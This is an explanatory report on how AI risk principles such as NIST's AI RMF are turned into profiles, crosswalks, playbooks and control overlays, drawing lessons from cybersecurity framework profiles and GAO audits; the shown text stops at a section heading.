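# From AI risk principles to sector profiles: how they are written, mapped and checked, and where meaning is lost

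## The documents between a risk principle and a control

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk management is the work of finding, measuring and reducing the harm that AI systems can do. Most published guidance on it is general. Governments and standards bodies ask for AI that is safe, fair or accountable, and leave each hospital, bank or software company to work out what its staff should do. Other documents, known as profiles, crosswalks, playbooks and overlays, sit between the general guidance and the daily work. Their writers adapt a general statement to one setting, pair it with a statement from another source, or turn it into tasks.

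Many of these documents start from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce the framework. It is intended for voluntary use by organizations of any size, in any sector.

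The documents in the middle exist because auditors can't check a text that general, and no detailed text fits every sector. One of the framework's outcomes, GOVERN 1.6, begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". A company with a half-finished spreadsheet and a company with a complete, current database could both claim to have met it, and an auditor would find little in the wording to dispute either claim. A rule that the chief pharmacist reviews the list of AI systems every thirty days is easy to check but useless to a bank.

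NIST deliberately kept its framework general, and lists "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" among the attributes that guided its work. It also does not prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organization is ready to bear. NIST says organizations should follow any existing risk criteria for their sector or profession, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves. Someone has to make these choices before an auditor has anything to examine.

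### Six layers

The table follows one idea, that of keeping track of the AI systems in use, from principle to evidence. The framework outcome and profile examples paraphrase NIST's documents, and the other four examples are invented.

| Layer | Who usually writes it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Governments, international bodies, companies | Rarely anyone, in law | An organization answers for the AI systems it uses. |
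| Framework outcome | National agencies, standards bodies | Nobody, in the case of the AI RMF, unless a law or contract refers to it | The organization has mechanisms to inventory its AI systems (GOVERN 1.6). |
| Profile | The framework's own author, a regulator, a trade association or a single organization | Nobody by itself; a law, a regulator or a contract can change that | Organizational policy defines any exemptions for generative AI inside other software. |
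| Control objective | Standards bodies, auditors, an organization's risk staff | Organizations that adopt it or seek a certificate based on it | The inventory covers every AI system in use, including those inside purchased software. |
| Control | The organization, often from a published catalog | The organization's staff, through internal policy; sometimes the organization itself, through law or contract | The IT asset manager enters each system before launch and compares the list with purchase records every quarter. |
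| Evidence | The organization produces it; an assessor decides whether it is enough | An organization that wants to pass the assessment | The dated list and the last four signed comparisons. |

A different person may work at each layer, and the one who signs the quarterly comparison has probably never read the principle.

Labels are also a poor guide to how specific a text is. Control AAT-01 in the Secure Controls Framework, a catalog of controls, calls for mechanisms to ensure that policies, processes, procedures and practices for AI risk are "in place, transparent and implemented effectively". Those words come almost unchanged from the heading of the AI RMF's first category, so AAT-01 is no easier to assess than the outcome it copies. The catalog lists AAT-01 as overlapping with a much narrower NIST action, documenting the origin and history of training data. A company could satisfy AAT-01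 with good general policies and still have no record of where its training data came from.

### How the AI RMF is built

Two parts make up the framework. Part 1 defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be, and then sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. These sit closest to what other documents call principles:

- validity and reliability: the system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it
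- safety: it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, and recovers from them
- accountability and transparency: people can get information about the system, and someone answers for its outcomes
- explainability and interpretability: people can learn how it reached an output and what that output means
- privacy: it safeguards people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by limiting what others can observe about them
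- fairness: its makers and users look for harmful bias and deal with it

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness, and relates accountability and transparency to all the other characteristics. It also warns of tradeoffs among the characteristics. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can then affect decisions about fairness. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and their thresholds to human judgment. A separate table relates the characteristics to the Recommendation on AI of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the proposed EU AI Act and two US policy documents. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* dates this table to January 26, 2023.

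Part 2 contains the Core, a list of outcomes under four functions. Each function has categories, and each category has subcategories, which are the smallest outcomes with their own numbers.

| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles, training and culture across the organization | 6 | 19 |
| Map | What a system is for, where it will run, whom it could affect | 5 | 18 |
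| Measure | Tests, metrics and the tracking of risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Whether to proceed, how to treat risks, how to respond to incidents | 4 | 13 |

The four functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern applies across the other three functions. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, go on to Map, and then to Measure or Manage, but it does not require a particular order. An organization may apply all the subcategories or choose some.

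Most of the subcategories describe a finished state without specifying who must bring it about. MAP 1.5, for example, reads in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented," with no deadline or number. A few are firmer, such as GOVERN 2.3, which makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. How strict MEASURE 2.6 is depends on the risk tolerance that the organization sets under MAP 1.5, because it calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed that tolerance. A profile writer who adapts one of these two subcategories without the other can therefore change the effect of both.

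### What NIST means by a profile

NIST defines a profile as an implementation of the functions, categories and subcategories for a specific setting or application, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. The documents called profiles look quite different from each other.

A use-case profile applies the framework to one kind of use, and NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or business process that many sectors share, such as large language models, cloud services or procurement. NIST also describes two kinds of temporal profile. A current profile records how an organization or sector manages AI risk today, and a target profile records the outcomes it wants. Comparing the two shows the gaps that the organization's action plan needs to address.

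These kinds can overlap. A bank could write a current and a target profile for its use of AI in hiring, keep both in a spreadsheet and never publish them. A federal agency's published guide to a technology is also a profile, so when a supplier says it "has a profile", the buyer still has to ask which kind.

NIST prescribes no template for any of them. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), the web version of the chapter, does not prescribe one either, and now carries a notice that the framework is being revised. A small company can therefore write two pages and an industry body two hundred. But when a profile omits a subcategory, readers cannot tell whether the writer considered it and left it out or never considered it, unless the writer explains.

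### Four documents, one subcategory

GOVERN 1.6 shows how a playbook, a profile, a crosswalk and an overlay differ. Under it, an organization has mechanisms to inventory its AI systems and gives those mechanisms resources according to its risk priorities.

A playbook turns the outcome into optional tasks. In its chapter on NIST's first function, *Govern*, the AI RMF Playbook suggests tasks for this subcategory that include naming a person or team to maintain the inventory and deciding which attributes to record, such as source code links, incident response plans and contact details. NIST prefers that the inventory cover all models or systems, or at a minimum those that are high-risk or used in high-stakes settings. Users may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, and NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety".

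A profile adapts the outcome to a setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), or GenAI Profile, lists three suggested actions under GOVERN 1.6. Generative AI is now built into ordinary office programs, a problem that older software inventories rarely had. One suggested action is therefore for organizations to define in their policies any inventory exemptions for such embedded systems.

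A crosswalk pairs the outcome with items in another document and gives no instructions. Microsoft supplied one, posted on NIST's website, that matches the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. The row for GOVERN 1.6 lists five items from the standard: resource documentation, data resources, tooling resources, system and computing resources, and human resources. These items cover a related but different subject, since a company could document the data, tools, computers and people behind one AI system and still have no list of its systems. NIST cautions that listing a crosswalk does not imply that NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other. Some crosswalks are coarser. *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* (2025), from the US standards committee INCITS, pairs whole categories, so GOVERN 1.6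 has no row of its own.

An overlay works on controls, which makes it the closest of the four to daily practice. Its writer starts from a catalog, such as NIST's Special Publication 800-53 on security and privacy, and adjusts selected controls for a particular use. In a draft outline for overlays on predictive AI, NIST (2026) describes the possible adjustments: recommended values for the blanks that the catalog leaves to each organization, changes to the control's wording, and additions to its explanatory discussion. One of the two use cases in the outline is software that screens job applicants. The worked control is AC-06, least privilege, and there NIST changes only the discussion, to cover the access rights of models and data pipelines as well as people. (The project has since changed its name, and NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* gives the new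 one.)

The outline lists no inventory control, so this overlay example for GOVERN 1.6 is invented. Suppose a catalog control reads: "The organization reviews its inventory of AI systems every [period chosen by the organization]." An overlay for hiring could set the period at 30 days and require the inventory to include every outside service that ranks applicants. An assessor could check both requirements. But the 30-day period is only as binding as the overlay, and NIST lets organizations use as many or as few suggestions from its AI overlays as apply to them.

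### Meaning loss and tailoring

Every one of these documents restates something that somebody else wrote, and the restatement can differ from the original in ways that matter. Five questions, asked first about the source clause and then about the text derived from it, bring the differences out:

1. Who must act?
2. On what?
3. On what trigger, that is, when or after what event?
4. How strictly?
5. Shown by what evidence?

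A change in any of the five answers is tailoring if the writer declares and justifies it, and meaning loss if the writer does not declare it.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a general framework has this sentence: "The product owner must have an independent team test every AI system before release and after each major update, and must keep the signed test report." Two writers adapt it for water utilities.

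Writer A produces: "Utilities should consider independent testing of high-risk AI systems before release and should document the results."

Writer B writes: "The plant manager must have an independent team test every AI system that can change a pump or valve setting, before release and after each major update, and must keep the signed test report." Writer B adds in a note: "We name the plant manager because utilities buy these systems and have no product owner. We leave out systems that cannot change plant settings, because their errors cannot alter the water supply. The company's general software policy still applies to them."

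| Question | Source | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Product owner | "Utilities", with no person named | Plant manager (declared) |
| On what? | Every AI system | High-risk systems | Systems that can change pump or valve settings (declared) |
| What trigger? | Release and each major update | Release | Release and each major update |
| How strictly? | Must | Should consider | Must |
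| What evidence? | Signed test report | Some record of results | Signed test report |

Writer A changed all five answers, but the sentence still sounds like the original. A utility could comply fully with the new version by considering a test and deciding against it.

Writer B also cut the scope, perhaps by as much as Writer A did, but wrote down the reason, so an engineer who reads the note can dispute it. The engineer could object that a forecasting system with no access to the pumps may still guide the operator who sets them, so its errors could affect the water supply.

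A derived text that answers a question the source leaves open removes nothing from the source. GOVERN 1.6 names no responsible person, so the Playbook's suggestion to name one only adds detail. The Playbook's fallback to high-risk systems does narrow the clause, but NIST openly presents it as a minimum and prefers a full inventory. A reader who took the ISO/IEC 42001 row as proof of equivalence would lose the object of the clause altogether.

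NIST's own documents contain cases of declared omission. Under MEASURE 1.1, organizations document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. The GenAI Profile states that it leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems because it focuses on risks with existing empirical evidence. It also states that it has actions for only some subcategories because the working group behind it focused on four topics. The first reason concerns the risks themselves, and anyone can revisit it when the evidence changes. The second explains how the gaps arose, but leaves open whether the missing outcomes matter less for generative AI. NIST adds that the activities in the AI RMF and the Playbook still apply, so a gap in the profile does not remove anything from the framework.

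Undeclared changes can be very small. Under GOVERN 1.2 of the AI RMF, organizations build the characteristics of trustworthy AI into their "policies, processes, procedures, and practices". The NIST Playbook drops "practices" from this subcategory and from GOVERN 1.3. Policies and procedures are written down, while practices are what staff do, so the shorter version is easier to satisfy with documents alone. The category heading above both subcategories keeps the word, but someone who copies the subcategories one by one into a compliance spreadsheet will miss it.

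## What cybersecurity framework profiles did and did not achieve

Cybersecurity had profiles nine years before AI did. NIST published its Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity in February 2014, after the president ordered the agency to lead work on a voluntary framework, and issued version 2.0 ten years later. Like the AI RMF, the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is divided into functions, categories and subcategories. Banks, manufacturers and federal agencies have used CSF profiles for years, and federal auditors have reviewed three times what was known about the framework's adoption.

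### Current and target profiles

The CSF has current and target profiles of the same kind as the AI RMF. In version 2.0, NIST gives five steps for making and using them:

1. Choose the scope, such as the whole company or only its payment systems.
2. Gather the policies, risk priorities, legal requirements and other information that the profile needs.
3. Fill in the current and target profiles, subcategory by subcategory.
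4. Compare the two and write an action plan for the gaps.
5. Carry out the plan and update the profile.

Under subcategory ID.AM-01, for example, an organization maintains inventories of its hardware. An imaginary clinic might write "laptops and servers listed, infusion pumps missing" as its current state and "every device on the network, updated weekly" as its target. Under the action plan, a technician would then have until June to add the pumps.

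NIST supplied only the outcome here. The clinic chose the devices, the weekly update and the deadline, and could have chosen an easier target and reached it sooner. Closing the gap moves the clinic toward its own goal, which may be too low.

A community profile gives a group of organizations a shared starting point. Its writers decide which outcomes matter most in their sector or for their technology, and each organization can copy those priorities into its own target profile. NIST's draft guide to community profiles divides the work into planning, development, use and maintenance, so someone has to maintain the profile after it is published.

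Profiles can be quite technical. NIST's draft *Open Radio Access Networks (O-RAN) CSF Profile for Federal Agencies* (2026) is for agencies that run a type of mobile network with open specifications. It describes how components that conform to an industry alliance's security specifications support particular CSF outcomes. A network manager can go from a general outcome to a specification that a supplier either meets or doesn't.

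### Blanks in the control catalog

By contrast, many controls in Special Publication 800-53, the catalog from which NIST's overlays start, contain blanks to fill in. NIST calls these blanks organization-defined parameters. The table traces the topic of software vulnerabilities from a CSF outcome to a control with its blanks filled in. The last row comes from the Revision 5 baselines of FedRAMP, the US program that authorizes cloud services for federal use.

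| Text | What the organization does | How often, and how fast? |
|---|---|---|
| CSF subcategory ID.RA-01 | Identifies, validates and records vulnerabilities | The subcategory has no interval or deadline |
| SP 800-53 control RA-05 | Scans for vulnerabilities and fixes the genuine ones | Two blanks, one for the scanning interval and one for the response time |
| FedRAMP's version of RA-05 | The same | Monthly scans; 30 days to fix high-risk vulnerabilities, 90 for moderate, 180 for low |

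An assessor who sees an unfilled blank in RA-05 knows that somebody still has a decision to make. ID.RA-01 has no blank, so a profile writer can copy it without choosing a deadline and the result will still look finished. Profile writers therefore have to check deliberately for missing values.

Filling in a control's blanks can also cause problems. A thirty-day deadline for installing updates may suit a cloud provider but be impossible for a factory that can install them only during an annual shutdown. Federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53 to their systems and adjust it where it doesn't fit, while a private company usually applies it only if a contract requires it or the company chooses to.

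### One profile for finance, another for factories

US banks answer to several supervisors, each of which had its own cybersecurity rules and questions. In October 2018 the financial sector, in consultation with NIST, published a profile that maps the CSF to those rules. The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit supported by financial firms and their trade associations, now maintains it.

The profile condensed more than 2,300 regulatory provisions into 277 diagnostic statements. Each is a sentence about the institution's security that staff can mark as true, partly true or false, with evidence attached, so it is closer to a control objective than to a CSF subcategory. Institutions whose failure would do less damage to the financial system answer fewer statements. Version 2.0, which the institute released in 2024 to match the new CSF, has 318. The increase does not by itself make the profile stricter,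 since writers can split one statement in two or add a new subject.

Version 1.0 of the profile also added functions for governance and for dependence on suppliers, which the CSF did not have at the time. NIST made Govern a function of its own in 2024. The additions are visible in the profile's structure, so they are easy to compare with the original.

Supervisors welcomed the profile but did not require it. In 2019 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, where the main banking supervisors coordinate, named it among several tools institutions could use, but endorsed none of them. The council retired its own assessment tool at the end of August 2025 and again mentioned the profile as one possible resource. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reports that officials at the Treasury, the lead agency for finance, said financial firms concentrate on what regulators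 require and were unlikely to implement the CSF unless regulators made them.

The finance profile solved a paperwork problem by letting a bank answer one set of questions and reuse the answers with several supervisors. This saves staff time even if security stays the same. Finance is one of the sectors where no one can say whether security also improved.

NIST's own profile for manufacturing, NISTIR 8183, first appeared in 2017 and started from the other end. Its writers began with five business objectives:

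- human safety
- environmental safety
- product quality
- production goals
- trade secrets

The manufacturing profile marks the subcategories that support each objective and describes what a manufacturer should do at low, moderate and high levels of potential impact. A plant engineer can see the reason for each priority, and that protecting workers may require different measures from protecting secrets. A bank's compliance officer would get more from the finance profile, which links each statement to a rule that an examiner will ask about.

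### Three audits

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. US policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as water, energy and finance, and gives nine federal agencies the lead in protecting them. In 2018, 2020 and 2022, GAO asked whether those agencies knew how far their sectors had adopted the CSF. In 2020 and 2022, it also asked whether adoption had improved anything.

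The 2018 review covered all 16 sectors. As the auditors reported in GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, none of the nine agencies had measured adoption, although writers had produced implementation guidance for 12 sectors. None of the sectors' industry councils had measures either. Federal officials and the councils did name four obstacles to adoption, and GAO later gave the number of councils behind each:

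- organizations may lack the money or staff (10 councils)
- they may lack the knowledge and skills (5)
- regulations and industry requirements may get in the way (8)
- other work may take priority (7)

For *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), GAO picked six high-risk sectors, asked industry bodies for lists of organizations that used the CSF, and randomly selected one large and one small or medium organization from each sector. All 12 were using the CSF, but this doesn't show how widely organizations had adopted it, because the lists contained only users.

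Six organizations used all of the framework and six used parts of it. Two of the partial users counted themselves as users because they followed ISO 27001, an international security standard that overlaps with the framework. Four organizations reported great improvement, six reported some and two reported little. One of the four that reported great improvement had compared its current and target states, and found that the framework's shared vocabulary helped it get a bigger security budget.

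The middle answer, "some improvement", doesn't necessarily mean that an organization needed the framework. GAO's example was an organization that benefited from the framework but could have achieved the same outcomes without it. One respondent in this group said it would have used another framework instead. The interviews covered 12 organizations, all of which used the framework and judged their own results. They are good evidence of how a framework can help inside a company, but they can't show how often it does or whether attackers succeed less often.

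At that point, two of the nine agencies had a method for measuring adoption, two were developing one, and five had not started. By November 2021, the lead agencies had determined adoption for three of the 16 sectors, and only "among certain entities" within them. They had taken first steps toward doing so in four other sectors and had taken none in the remaining nine.

Even the successes depended on what an agency counted as adoption. The Department of Defense found that about 95 percent of the relevant contracts contained a clause requiring the controls in another NIST document, which the department had mapped to the CSF. The clause doesn't show that a contractor implemented the controls, and the department's inspector general had reported in 2019 that the department did not always track this consistently. Meaning was lost because contract clauses had replaced working safeguards as the evidence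 of adoption.

Other attempts to measure use produced limited data. The Department of Energy counted 2,253 downloads of a security toolkit by 1,940 organizations, but someone who downloads a toolkit may never open it. The Department of Homeland Security surveyed small and midsize technology businesses and got 100 replies, 63 of them from users. The Department of Agriculture sent questions to about 350 representatives of the food sector, but too few answered for the results to be useful.

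### Why nobody measured improvement

Measuring improvement is harder than counting users. GAO asked the nine lead agencies what stood in the way:

| Difficulty | Agencies that named it |
|---|---|
| Use of the framework is voluntary, so organizations don't have to report | 8 |
| Nobody can isolate the framework's direct effect | 5 |
| Precise measures of improvement are hard to develop | 3 |
| No central system exists for sharing the information | 3 |
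| Some sectors lack a cybersecurity culture and capacity | 3 |

Energy officials explained the second difficulty with an example. If a company installs a tool according to the framework's standards and the tool stops an attack, it is unclear whether the framework or the tool should get the credit, because the company might have bought the tool anyway. Finance has the further problem that it includes some 800,000 organizations and the Treasury says it has no authority to make them answer.

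The auditors had asked NIST to set time frames for its measurement work and the nine agencies to collect and report improvements. As of June 2026, the web page tracking the ten recommendations in GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) lists eight as closed and implemented. Energy's is open and partly addressed because the department has not documented its recent efforts. Treasury's is also open, and the financial sector, which has perhaps the most carefully built profile, still has no agreed way to find out what that profile achieved.

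For some of the other eight recommendations, "implemented" overstates what was achieved. In food and agriculture, the agencies consulted their sector, as GAO had asked, and GAO closed the recommendation even though they concluded that the extent of improvement was unknown because companies were unwilling to share information. The nine earlier recommendations, from 2018, concern adoption and show a similar pattern. Most agencies have since found some way to measure adoption, but it is unknown in food and agriculture, and as of February 2025 GAO was still waiting for a time frame from Treasury.

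The agencies did produce some figures along the way:

| Who measured | What they found | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | 146 water utilities went from 38 to 50 percent of the framework's activities over three assessments | The utilities volunteered, reported on themselves and got expert help at the same time |
| Department of Defense | Contractors that repeated a resilience analysis improved the related practices by 42 percent on average | Contractors that come back for a second analysis may be the keener ones |
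| Department of Health and Human Services | Hospitals that answered a survey had adopted 70.7 percent of the framework | A single survey shows a level and no change |
| Department of Homeland Security | Known exploited vulnerabilities on the networks it scanned fell, on average, between April 2022 and June 2023 | Organizations enrolled by choice, and the department tied the fall to its own performance goals, which align with the CSF |

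The water figure rose by 12 percentage points, which GAO also gives as an increase of about 32 percent. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the percent increase may picture a much larger change.

The fall in exploited vulnerabilities comes closest to a security result, because attackers are known to use these weaknesses. But a network can have fewer of them and still suffer a worse attack. None of the four figures compares the number or cost of incidents at organizations that use the framework with those at similar organizations that don't. A study that did so would be fairly strong evidence, especially if it followed companies from before they adopted the framework. These figures make it reasonable to believe that profiles and assessments get organizations to adopt more security practices, but it remains unproven that profiles and assessments reduce attacks or losses.

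### NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI

NIST is now applying the same form to AI. In a preliminary draft of a community profile, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, go through the subcategories of CSF 2.0 with three focus areas in mind:

- Secure: protecting an organization's AI systems, including models, data, prompts and supply chains
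- Defend: using AI for security work, such as sorting real threats from the mass of daily alerts
- Thwart: preparing for attackers who use AI themselves

The draft proposes priorities and considerations for each focus area. It deliberately leaves AI undefined, so it covers everything from search engines to agents. It also assumes that the reader's organization already has a cybersecurity program, so a small firm without one would have to build it first.

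NIST discussed the draft at a workshop in January 2026, where participants raised the need for a consistent AI vocabulary and asked whether the profile would stay stable over time. In a paper for a working session that April, NIST (2026) proposed changes for the next draft. The project is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, because an executive order of September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Anyone searching for these documents now needs both terms.

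The control overlays for AI are meant to be the more practical companion. According to the January 2026 outline for predictive AI, NIST staff match the attacks and remedies in NIST's published taxonomy of attacks on AI to controls in the SP 800-53 catalog. They then identify which controls an organization should already have, assuming it has implemented the catalog's baseline for moderate-impact systems, and adapt the selected controls to the use case.

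The overlay outline's summary table lists 11 sample controls. For ten of them, NIST plans to change only the explanatory discussion. For RA-05, the vulnerability control, it also plans to recommend a value for a blank. None of the 11 gets new requirement wording. The list is incomplete and NIST has asked for comments, so the published overlay may go further. If it doesn't, organizations will get plenty of advice but still have to choose most of the values themselves.

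The schedule has slipped too. NIST intended to release the first two volumes for comment by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. The NIST project page, updated on October 20, still listed the January outline as the latest text on predictive AI.

### AI harms outside a cybersecurity profile

Megas and colleagues explicitly exclude considerations beyond cybersecurity from the scope of their draft. This is sensible, since a profile that tried to cover every AI harm would be of little use to a security team. It becomes a problem when a company relies on the profile alone to manage AI risk. The table applies the scope statement to six invented events.

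| Event | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a hospital's diagnostic model | Yes | Secure covers models and data |
| An AI monitoring tool overlooks an intrusion | Yes | Defend covers the weaknesses of AI in security work |
| Criminals use AI to write convincing phishing emails | Yes | Thwart covers attacks that use AI |
| A chatbot helps a user plan a crime offline | No | The misuse is not an attack on anyone's computers |
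| An intact, correctly configured chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose | Mostly no | The draft mentions that AI makes mistakes, but no security failure has occurred |
| A résumé screener works as designed and ranks women lower | No | The harm is discrimination, and no attacker took part |

One of the draft's examples shows how close the two subjects can be. Megas and colleagues list insurers' use of AI to set premiums under Secure. A security team could fully protect the pricing model from theft and tampering while the model still charged some customers unfairly.

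The overlays have the same boundary because of how NIST develops them. They are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, and NIST staff start from a list of attacks, which makes harms without an attacker hard to identify. Discrimination is an obvious worry in the outline's résumé-screening case. Several of the candidate controls cover privacy, including consent and the quality of personal information, and these could help if a screener uses wrong data about an applicant. They wouldn't help much if the data are accurate but the model has learned from years of biased hiring.

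### Where the comparison with AI holds

The cybersecurity precedent applies fairly well to the security of AI systems. These systems face attackers, NIST has a taxonomy of attacks, and most of the controls, such as restricting access, already exist. The finance profile's main achievement should also carry over, since companies that face overlapping AI rules have the same reason to want one set of questions. Treasury's observation that firms do what their regulators require should apply to AI too.

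The comparison with cybersecurity is weaker when the harm has no attacker. A bank and its supervisor agree that a stolen customer database is bad, but they may disagree about whether a lending model is fair. One might look for equal approval rates across groups and the other for equal error rates, and a model usually can't deliver both when the groups differ in how often they repay. A profile writer has to pick a measure or leave the choice to the user, and either decision changes what an organization does.

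Repairs are also less settled for AI than for ordinary software, where a company can often remove a flaw by installing an update, then scan again to confirm that it has gone. Megas and colleagues warn that AI vulnerabilities are harder to identify, verify and diagnose, and that some are inherent in the model or its training data. "Fix within 30 days" is a reasonable way to fill the blank in RA-05 for ordinary software, but no one could honestly promise that deadline for a model that sometimes invents facts.

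Homeland Security could count exploited vulnerabilities because security teams share a catalog of them and have software that looks for them. Someone writing an AI profile for hiring has no such list of confirmed defects to scan for. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) brought together more than 400 participants to discuss AI incidents, including attacks on AI and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It identified future work on collecting evidence, sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

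Cybersecurity had a head start on all these points, and its lead agencies still could not say whether the framework had made most sectors safer. Sponsors of AI profiles should expect at least as much difficulty. They could avoid some of it by deciding before publication what they will count, which organizations will serve as a comparison, and who has to report. Eight of the nine agencies ran into the problem of who has to report, and better wording in the profile would not have helped them.

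## How to write an AI risk profile, choice by choice

The writer of an AI risk profile makes seven choices: the setting and the reader, whose harm counts, which subcategories to keep, what comes first, where to set the thresholds, who is responsible, and what counts as done. It helps to make them in that order, because the early ones limit the later ones. For example, the writer can't name a responsible person without first deciding whether the reader runs a water plant or sells software to one.

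NIST now has to make all seven choices for a profile it has only begun. Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* on April 7, 2026 that the agency would write an AI RMF profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

### NIST's plan for critical infrastructure

The profile is mainly for operators of power grids, water plants and similar systems. It should guide them toward "specific risk management practices to consider", and then help them tell developers and suppliers what they require. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, lists energy, water and transportation as example sectors.

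Sheh and Stanley promise to address these sectors' strict requirements, including deterministic behavior, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. They also promise to support rigorous testing, consider attacks at every stage of a system's life, and provide shared definitions for terms that AI specialists and plant engineers may use differently.

Each promise still needs decisions, such as whether a model itself must be deterministic or only its controller. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. Many language models aren't deterministic because they choose their words partly at random, but a plant could still put one behind an ordinary controller that always reacts in the same way. The concept note includes both robots with deterministic controllers and diagnostic assistants that are themselves deterministic. Suppliers could sell many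 more products if the requirement applied only to the controller. Requiring a deterministic model also wouldn't ensure correct output, since the model could recommend the same wrong dose every time.

A fail-safe system ends up in a safe state when it breaks down, but which state is safe depends on the equipment. If the AI running a chlorine pump fails, stopping the pump prevents an overdose, at least until the lack of chlorine becomes the greater danger, whereas stopping the supply pumps when their AI fails could leave a hospital without water. Graceful degradation, where a system keeps working at a lower level, may suit the supply pumps better. The profile will have to name a safe state for each type of equipment or tell operators to choose one.

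Sharing definitions has become harder since April. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the executive order that renamed AI also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* uses its own definitions to avoid confusion with other uses of the same terms. (Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes.) A profile writer can copy an existing definition or write a new one. Copying makes it easier to use two documents together, if the writer says which version is the source.

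Sheh and Stanley set no thresholds, priorities or timetable, and they don't divide responsibilities between operators and suppliers. They ask the public for use cases, points of confusion and existing policies that need reinterpreting for AI.

No draft seems to have followed. NIST's AI program page listed none as of its September 30, 2026 update. NIST took about ten months to go from a concept paper to a preliminary draft of its cybersecurity profile for AI, and a roadmap that NIST (2026) showed in May has an initial public draft and a third workshop still to come before the final version. A utility that needs an AI profile next year should probably plan to write its own.

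### The setting and the reader

A profile can cover a technology, a sector or a single use. A broad profile reaches more readers and saves several groups from writing the same text, while a narrow one can be specific. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, give a reason for being specific about infrastructure: an AI model that fails at a bank may send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, but an AI-enabled control system that fails at a utility may cut off power or water.

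Even "critical infrastructure" is very broad. The concept note's examples range from autonomous robots to software that monitors compliance, and a rule about fail-safe controllers is of little use to people buying compliance software. When the setting is too wide, the writer ends up adding "where applicable" to many clauses, and each reader has to decide what applies.

The reader of a profile could be an executive who approves budgets, an engineer who runs the plant, a purchasing officer or a supplier. Sheh and Stanley want steps for people at any level of AI expertise. This is a worthy aim, but organizations also differ in staff. A large power company may have a team for AI risk, while a small town's water department may have two operators and a part-time IT contractor. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center,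 lists disparities in resources among its findings. One solution is to write the main text for the small organization and put the harder material in an annex.

Writers also have to seek out these readers. NIST lists about 80 submissions on the draft of its GenAI Profile, including ones from OpenAI, Meta, the American Bankers Association and Kaiser Permanente, but none from a water or electricity utility.

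### Whose harm counts

Suppose a water utility uses AI to decide which households to disconnect for unpaid bills, and it wrongly disconnects forty of them. The utility loses a few thousand dollars in reconnection costs and gets some bad press. One household includes a patient who needs running water for dialysis at home. The profile writer's choice of whose harm to count determines whether this is a small risk or a severe one.

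One option is to start from the organization. In October 2026, NIST published a draft on technology risk in general. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) explains that the approach lets organizations express risks "in financial, mission, and reputational terms". Executives can then compare an AI failure with a lawsuit or a flood and divide the budget accordingly. The weakness is that harm to outsiders counts only if it also harms the organization.

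The US State Department took the other option in its *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). The profile uses the AI RMF's four functions to help governments, companies and civil society groups respect international human rights, such as privacy, free expression and equal treatment. It starts with the people a system could affect, including those who never bought or used it. Human rights specialists usually judge severity as the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights do, by how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether it can be put right. The dialysis patient's case ranks high by that standard, even if the utility pays nothing.

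Starting from people takes more work because someone has to find out who they are and talk to them, and the results are hard to turn into a budget. But the AI RMF covers risks to individuals, organizations and society, so a profile that counts only the organization's losses leaves out part of its scope. The omission shows up later in the risk register, which gives a dollar figure for every entry without mentioning customers.

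The human-rights profile has had little institutional support since. It is now in the State Department's archive of web pages from the Biden administration. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page presents the GenAI Profile and the critical-infrastructure concept note but doesn't mention the State Department's profile. Organizations can still use the profile, but they can't count on updates.

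### Which subcategories to keep, drop or add

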